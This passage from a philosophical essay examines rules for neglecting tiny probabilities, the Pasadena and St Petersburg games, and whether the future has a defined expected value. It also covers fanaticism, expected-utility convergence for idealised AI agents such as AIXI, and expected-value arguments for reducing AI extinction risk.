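These are sensible prices, but Smith's principle does not require anyone to pay them, because it only permits agents to ignore small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone who follows the principle may still pay a huge amount for the St Petersburg game. A player whose threshold is 1/2^1,000,000 would pay about a million.

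The title of Smith's paper refers to a related thesis, evaluative compositionality, which holds that the values and probabilities of a gamble's outcomes determine the value a rational agent places on the gamble. Smith denies that rationality requires this. Suppose two players agree on every payoff and probability, but one ignores outcomes with probabilities below 1 in 500 and the other ignores those below 1 in 1,000. The first values the Pasadena game at 0.64 and the second at 0.75, and on Smith's view both may be rational.

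The principle can accommodate a shuffled pack of cards because Smith lets the threshold vary from lottery to lottery. Each arrangement has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, and it would be absurd to ignore them all, since one is certain to come up. But the threshold for the cards can be set below that probability, so that no arrangement is ignored. Read literally, the principle places no constraint on any lottery with finitely many outcomes, because a threshold below the smallest probability satisfies it and excludes nothing. It makes a difference only when there are infinitely many outcomes and hence no smallest probability.

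It is harder to say what counts as one outcome. Suppose the house splits each Pasadena loss into a thousand equally likely losses that differ slightly and average to the original loss. Nobody would care about the change. But each loss is now a thousand times less probable, so Buffon's threshold removes every loss after toss 2, while the wins still count up to toss 13. The game's value rises from 0.73 to 1.59. Kosonen mentions merging outcomes that have the same utility, but these utilities differ slightly. A much lower threshold would shrink the distortion, though the principle does not require the player to use one.

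Reducing the weight of small probabilities without ignoring them does not solve the problem either. Lara Buchak's theory of risk (2013) reduces their weight, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough, so Buchak also needs a cutoff.

### What neglect costs

Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that probabilities cannot be rationally neglected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Isaacs showed that Smith's principle, combined with a consistency principle that Smith also accepts, sometimes leads an agent to take arbitrarily much risk for arbitrarily little reward. The agent can avoid this only by violating dominance.

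The Pasadena game shows how the two problems are connected. Suppose a copy of the game pays 0.05 more in every state. A player who applies a threshold of 1 in 1,000 to the original and 1 in 500 to the copy values the original at 0.75 and the copy at 0.69. The player therefore prefers the original, even though it pays less however the coin lands. To avoid this, the player must ignore the same tosses in both games, such as all those after the ninth.

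A third gamble on the same coin pays the player 0.01 if heads comes by the ninth toss. Otherwise, the player loses a million plus the number of tosses. Each possible loss has a probability below 1 in 1,000, so the player ignores them all and accepts the gamble, even though the total chance of losing is 1 in 512. The player would still accept if the losses were a billion times larger.

Smith replied later in 2016. He questioned whether his view has the implication Isaacs described, and argued that even if it does, the implication is not undesirable. The second argument is hard to accept for a loss with a probability of 1 in 512. It is easier to accept at one in a trillion, but the principle is not restricted to probabilities that small.

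Kosonen also objects that fixed thresholds violate the mixing rule in the standard axioms of preference. Suppose a player ignores any chance below 1 in 1,000. A ticket with a 1 in 600 chance of winning 6,000 is worth 10 to this player. A coin toss that yields the ticket on heads is worth nothing, because it gives only a 1 in 1,200 chance of winning.

A player who holds that coin toss will pay 0.1 to exchange it for one that yields 1 on heads. If heads comes up, the player will pay another 5 to exchange the 1 for the ticket. The player therefore has the ticket but is 5.1 poorer if the coin lands heads, and is 0.1 poorer if it lands tails. Without trading, the player would have had the same ticket on heads and lost nothing on tails. Smith's variable threshold lets the player avoid this loss by using a lower threshold for the first coin toss, but the player then needs a rule for when to lower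 the threshold.

Small risks can also add up across people. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone celebrates by firing into the air over a crowd. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, so the shot seems better for each person, but it will very probably injure someone.

Hájek and Jackson doubt that any threshold will sort the cases correctly. They borrow an example from Patrick Kaczmarek, in which a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of people and will release it if you hand over your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Handing over the wallet seems fairly reasonable, even though the chance of snow is tiny. It seems much less reasonable to give the wallet to a stranger who promises an enormous reward by magic.

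### Tolerance and the job of decision theory

Smith's argument for the principle begins with the norm that agents should ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. He says that nobody has to follow a norm with infinite precision, so any norm that includes an exact number must have some margin within which an agent still counts as following it. He concludes that agents may also ignore outcomes with a probability close enough to zero.

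Tolerances make sense when a small error has small effects. A carpenter may cut a shelf half a millimetre short because it will still fit. In most lotteries, ignoring a very improbable outcome also changes the expected value very little. In the Pasadena game, however, the outcomes after the ninth toss have a combined probability of only 1/512, but their probability-weighted gains and losses each add up to infinity. These outcomes have no expected value of their own, so we cannot call ignoring them a small error.

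The player also does not need a tolerance to allow for missing information, since the rules of the game fix every probability exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that full precision is a realistic goal in the St Petersburg game. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends ignoring small probabilities on evidential grounds. That defence may suit guesses about remote possibilities, but it does not apply to a fair coin.

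Whether this defeats Smith depends partly on what decision theory is for. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, suggested that failure in an extreme case counts more against a claim to have found a fundamental truth than against practical advice about everyday life. Hájek answered that philosophers often make such claims, and that extreme cases are a good way to test them. He also warned about the word "the" in the instruction to do the thing that maximises expected utility. Several options may tie, or there may be no maximum because the options get better without end. The instruction fails for a different reason in the Pasadena game, which has no expected value to compare.

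If decision theory describes an ideally rational agent, Smith's tolerance is hard to justify, because such an agent has no trouble with precision. If it is meant to guide ordinary people, a tolerance is more reasonable. But even they can order pizza without ignoring small probabilities, because principal values, like weak expectations, give a one-in-a-trillion chance of the Pasadena game almost no weight. Principal values also agree with ordinary expected values wherever those are finite. For the Pasadena game, at least, that makes supplementing expected value theory more attractive than revising it as Smith does.

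## The value of the future, fanaticism and AI risk, 2016 to 2026

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, which began as a working paper in 2022 and appeared in the journal *Ergo* in 2026, Wilkinson argues that humanity's future may itself have no defined expected value. This is less contrived than the pizza example, which needs a remote chance that someone runs a very strange game.

This is a problem for anyone who accepts that a life matters equally whenever and wherever someone lives it, that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total value, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected total. On this view, if the future makes every option's expected total undefined, no option is better than any other. Even two breakfast cereals with exactly the same effects are not equally good, because neither has an expected value.

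Wilkinson's main argument uses a model of the distant future rather than relying on the chance that someone will one day run a Pasadena game. Giving an outcome a probability of zero may be overconfident, but giving zero probability to one particular probability distribution over infinitely many outcomes is less clearly so.

### Settlements that multiply and die out

Our evidence is almost no help in predicting particular events after some very remote date. If people survive until then, they may live in many settlements, so far apart that the expansion of the universe keeps a disaster in one from reaching the others. Each year, every settlement has a fixed chance of dying out and an equal or greater fixed chance of founding another. The total value of this future is the number of settlement-years multiplied by the average value of each. That average is as likely to be negative as positive,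 because the future may contain immense misery.

The exact probabilities are complicated, so Wilkinson replaces them with a simpler distribution, the Aquila game. Its probability density at value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5)

where a and b are positive constants. For large v this is close to a/v^1.5, so multiplying by v leaves a/√v. Adding up the gains as far as some large value V gives roughly 2a√V, which grows without limit. The losses do the same, and the expected value is undefined.

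The game has no weak expectation either. The chance of a total with absolute value above x is about 4a/√x, and multiplying that by x gives 4a√x. The thin-tails condition requires this product to shrink to zero as x increases, but it grows. Averaging n plays makes the spread roughly n times as wide as that of a single play.

The model would fail if endless growth were physically impossible or if a single disaster could destroy every settlement, but Wilkinson argues that we do not know that either is true. If the model has any positive probability, the expected value of the future as a whole is undefined, just as it is for the pizza. Wilkinson also drops the assumption that good and bad futures are equally likely. The skewed Aquila game has a larger constant a on one side of zero than on the other, and its expected value is still undefined.

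A more serious difficulty is that the step from the model to the game requires a strong assumption, that settlements die out and multiply at exactly the same rate. The density falls off as 1/v^1.5 only in that case, according to the exact formula, which Wilkinson gives in a footnote. If settlements die out faster than they multiply, very large totals are exponentially unlikely and the expected value exists. If they multiply faster, there is a positive chance that they never die out, which makes the total infinite, and Wilkinson had set infinite values aside.

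The conclusion survives without the tie, however. Suppose the death rate exceeds the birth rate by r per year. Starting with one settlement, the expected number after s years is e^(−rs), and adding this up over all years gives 1/r expected settlement-years. Now suppose we do not know r and spread our probability evenly between 0 and some maximum K. The expected number of settlement-years is then

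(1/K) × ∫ (1/r) dr, from r = 0 to r = K,

which is infinite. The excess is ten times less likely to lie between K/100 and K/10 than between K/10 and K, but settlements last ten times as long there, so each range adds the same amount, as each toss does in the St Petersburg game. If settlement-years may be good or bad, the expected value is undefined again. The chance of more than x settlement-years now shrinks in proportion to 1/x, which is faster than in the Aquila game but still too slow for a weak expectation.

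In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about how long the future will last. A known, constant yearly risk of extinction gives a finite expected duration, but if we spread our probability for that risk evenly over (0, K], the expected duration is infinite.

Both results depend on how much probability we give to rates very close to zero. For example, if the probability density of r shrank in proportion to r, the expected number of settlement-years would be only 2/K. Nobody can measure rates that small, so the evidence for and against the future having an expected value is equally thin.

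### Saving a life or reducing extinction risk

Wilkinson tests rival theories on several decisions, two of which distinguish the theories well. The first is whether to save a life now, when doing so would not change the prospects of the distant future. Saving the life adds some value s to every outcome of the Aquila game. Relative expectations settle this decision because the two options differ by s at every rank.

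The second decision is whether to reduce the risk of extinction. Doing so raises the probability of the Aquila game, rather than extinction with a value of 0, from q to p. When the outcomes of the two options are matched by rank, the option with the higher chance of survival has better outcomes at the top and worse ones at the bottom. The gains and the losses each add up to infinity, so the relative expectation is undefined.

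Wilkinson's solution is invariant value. We line up an option's outcomes from worst to best, cut probability ε from each end, and take the expected value of what is left. The invariant value is the limit as ε shrinks to zero. For the Aquila game it is 0, because the gains and losses cancel at every stage, and if a life is also saved, it is s. Reducing extinction risk makes no difference if the game is symmetric, since a larger chance of something worth 0 is still worth 0.

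A skewed game has no finite invariant value, so Wilkinson compares options with a relative version. We match outcomes by rank, subtract, trim both ends of the list of differences, and again let ε shrink. To see what this does, suppose the chance of a future better than x is about g/√x for large x, and the chance of one worse than −x is about h/√x. After trimming, the expected value of the game is about (g² − h²)/ε. A probability p of playing multiplies both g and h by p, so raising the probability of survival from q to p is worth about

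(p² − q²)(g² − h²)/ε.

If good futures have the thicker tail, the value of an increase in the chance of survival grows without limit as ε shrinks, while the value of a life saved now stays at s. With g = 0.6 and h = 0.4, raising the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.500001 is worth a billion at ε = 2 × 10^−16. So the relative version ranks any gain in the chance of a positively skewed future, however small, above every finite present good. If bad futures have the thicker tail, it ranks the same gain below doing nothing, however much present good comes with it.

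Sprenger and Heesen called trimming equal shares from both ends question-begging in the case of repeated Pasadena games. Wilkinson answers that no other way of trimming the two ends gives every symmetric prospect the value at its centre. This is a good reason for anyone who already thinks that symmetric gains and losses should cancel, but whether they should is part of the dispute.

### Mixing, doubling and the order of summation

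Relative invariant values also violate independence, the standard axiom about mixing. The table shows a case where C is a game with no bad tail, with g = 2 and h = 0.

| Prospect | g | h | g² − h² | g − h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| A or C on a coin flip | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| B or C on a coin flip | 3 | 1.5 | 6.75 | 1.5 |

A is better than B, but B mixed with C is better than A mixed with C, which violates independence. Wilkinson accepts this violation because *Flummoxing expectations* (Wilkinson, 2024) proves that any theory that keeps independence must give up one of several other very plausible conditions.

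The last column uses a different method, in which Ord assigns infinite sums values among the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. Roughly, the sequence of a sum's running totals represents its value. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls the infinite number they represent ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is then worth 2ω, and adding 7 to one of its terms raises its value to 2ω + 7.

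Ord evaluates a gamble by adding up the contributions of its outcomes level by level, in order of value. This method makes a skewed Aquila game worth about (g − h)√ω. A probability p of playing the game is worth p times as much, so if A beats B, it still does after both are mixed with C (the mixing rule). But doubling every payoff makes the game worth only √2 times as much, when it should be worth twice as much, because half of the old range of outcomes now lies beyond ω. Trimming by rank doubles the value correctly but violates the mixing rule.

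Ord acknowledges the problem with doubling, and says that the answers depend on the order of summation. The St Petersburg game is worth ω if it is added up toss by toss, but only log₂ ω, rounded down, if it is added up by size of prize, which is infinitely smaller. The finer number system therefore does not remove the difficulty that Nover and Hájek raised with their dropped cards. Someone still has to choose an order, and Ord gives no decisive reason for his choice. He suggests that it might be better to rank the outcomes from worst to best and add over probability, which is close to what Wilkinson does.

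### An extreme verdict and no verdict

Wilkinson's ranking of survival above all present goods is an extreme view related to fanaticism, which holds that for any sure finite good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) also applies the term to the view that for any bad outcome, some tiny chance of a disaster is even worse.

Fanaticism and undefined expected value are separate problems. Expected value theory is fanatical even about gambles with only two outcomes, where the expected values are defined. It ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion lives above saving one life for certain, because the expected numbers of lives saved are 2 and 1. People object to that ranking, whereas the theory gives no ranking when an option's expected value is undefined. A method that supplies a ranking can solve this problem but introduce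 fanaticism. In ordinary fanaticism, the prize must grow with the sure good it has to beat, but in Wilkinson's case the same small increase in the chance of survival beats every sure good, however large.

Fanaticism is hard to avoid without accepting something else unattractive. Suppose we start with a sure good and repeatedly exchange it for a prize a thousand times larger, at 99 per cent of the previous probability. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning anything is about 2 in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory implies one of three results.

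- **Recklessness.** The final gamble is better than the sure good, and the same holds for smaller probabilities still.
- **Timidity.** At some step it is acceptable to turn down an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- **Non-transitivity.** Each gamble may be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

Ord says that his own theory is fanatical. His best guess is that the remedy is a limit on how much morality can demand. A tiny chance of an enormous good might be better than a smaller good that is certain, but we might still be permitted to choose the smaller good.

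Another option is risk sensitivity, which takes the expectation of a utility rather than of total value. This utility rises more and more slowly as outcomes get better and falls more and more slowly as they get worse. Wilkinson uses the square root as an example and says that it gives the Aquila game an expected utility of 0, but the square root doesn't grow slowly enough. Multiplying √v by a/v^1.5 gives a/v, whose sum over large values still grows without limit, like a logarithm. A cube root gives a/v^(7/6), which has a finite sum, so the game's expected utility is 0. A large enough present good can then outrank a small gain in the chance of survival.

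Taking the cube root has a drawback even in ordinary cases, since a half chance of 8, measured from zero, is worth no more than a sure 1. It is also still fanatical, because utility has no upper limit. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize beats a sure good of size x once the prize exceeds 10^18 times x. And if the tails are thicker than in the Aquila game, as Wilkinson thinks likely, expected utility may be undefined even with the cube root. A utility function with an upper and a lower limit avoids all these failures, but it leads to timidity. Wilkinson's own reservation is that such a function would serve to make the sums converge rather than to reflect anyone's attitude to risk.

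### Ideal agents and astronomical stakes

Researchers who study idealised AI faced the same choice earlier. Their standard model is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that, for a simple version of such an agent, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

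De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. The agent's utility depends on what it perceives, and a program can compute a lower bound on the probability of each computable environment. If programs can also identify perceptions with arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low utility, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

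The proof uses the largest number that any of the first n computer programs outputs. This number exceeds any function that a program can compute for infinitely many n. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs an environment in which the agent gets at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments can't shrink fast enough to compensate, because a program can compute a lower bound on them. So infinitely many environments have a utility greater than 1 divided by their probability, and each adds at least 1 to the sum. This also rules out a weak expectation, since the chance of a utility of at least u is at least 1/u for arbitrarily large u.

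No computer can run an agent of this kind, so the theorem does not show that any existing AI system has undefined expected utilities. But the problem can arise without any assumptions about space settlement. If utility depends on perceptions, it is enough that the agent's utility function is unbounded and that it gives every computable environment a nonzero probability.

De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest remedy. AIXI has one, because it adds up rewards from a finite set and discounts later ones. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that an optimal policy also exists for more general utility functions if they are continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, any continuous utility function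 is bounded, so this result doesn't cover the unbounded ones de Blanc considered.

A future with no defined expected value matters more directly to an argument about extinction, from AI or any other cause. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a hundred years, that allows at least 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10^8, is then worth at least 10^16 × 10^−8 = 100 million lives.

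The multiplication gives the gain in expected value only if the future has a defined expected value, given that we survive. Bostrom offers 10^16 as a cautious figure, because people might also settle space. If larger futures could only add value, this caution would be sound, just as the full St Petersburg game is worth at least as much as its ten-toss version. But if larger futures may also be terrible, they resemble the later tosses of the Pasadena game, and leaving them out is not cautious. Invariant value can restore the argument and even strengthen it, but only if good futures have the thicker tail and one accepts its method of trimming.

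One can argue for reducing AI risk without this step. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety measure cuts the chance that AI kills everyone now alive from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 80 million lives in expectation. The number of deaths lies between 0 and 8 billion, so its expected value exists whatever happens in the distant future. A change of 1 in 100 is also far above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so someone who ignores tiny probabilities can accept the calculation.

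Because the calculation leaves out future people, a strict believer in Wilkinson's three claims cannot use it to work out which option is best overall. Someone who thinks that the deaths of people now alive are reason enough to act can still find it persuasive.
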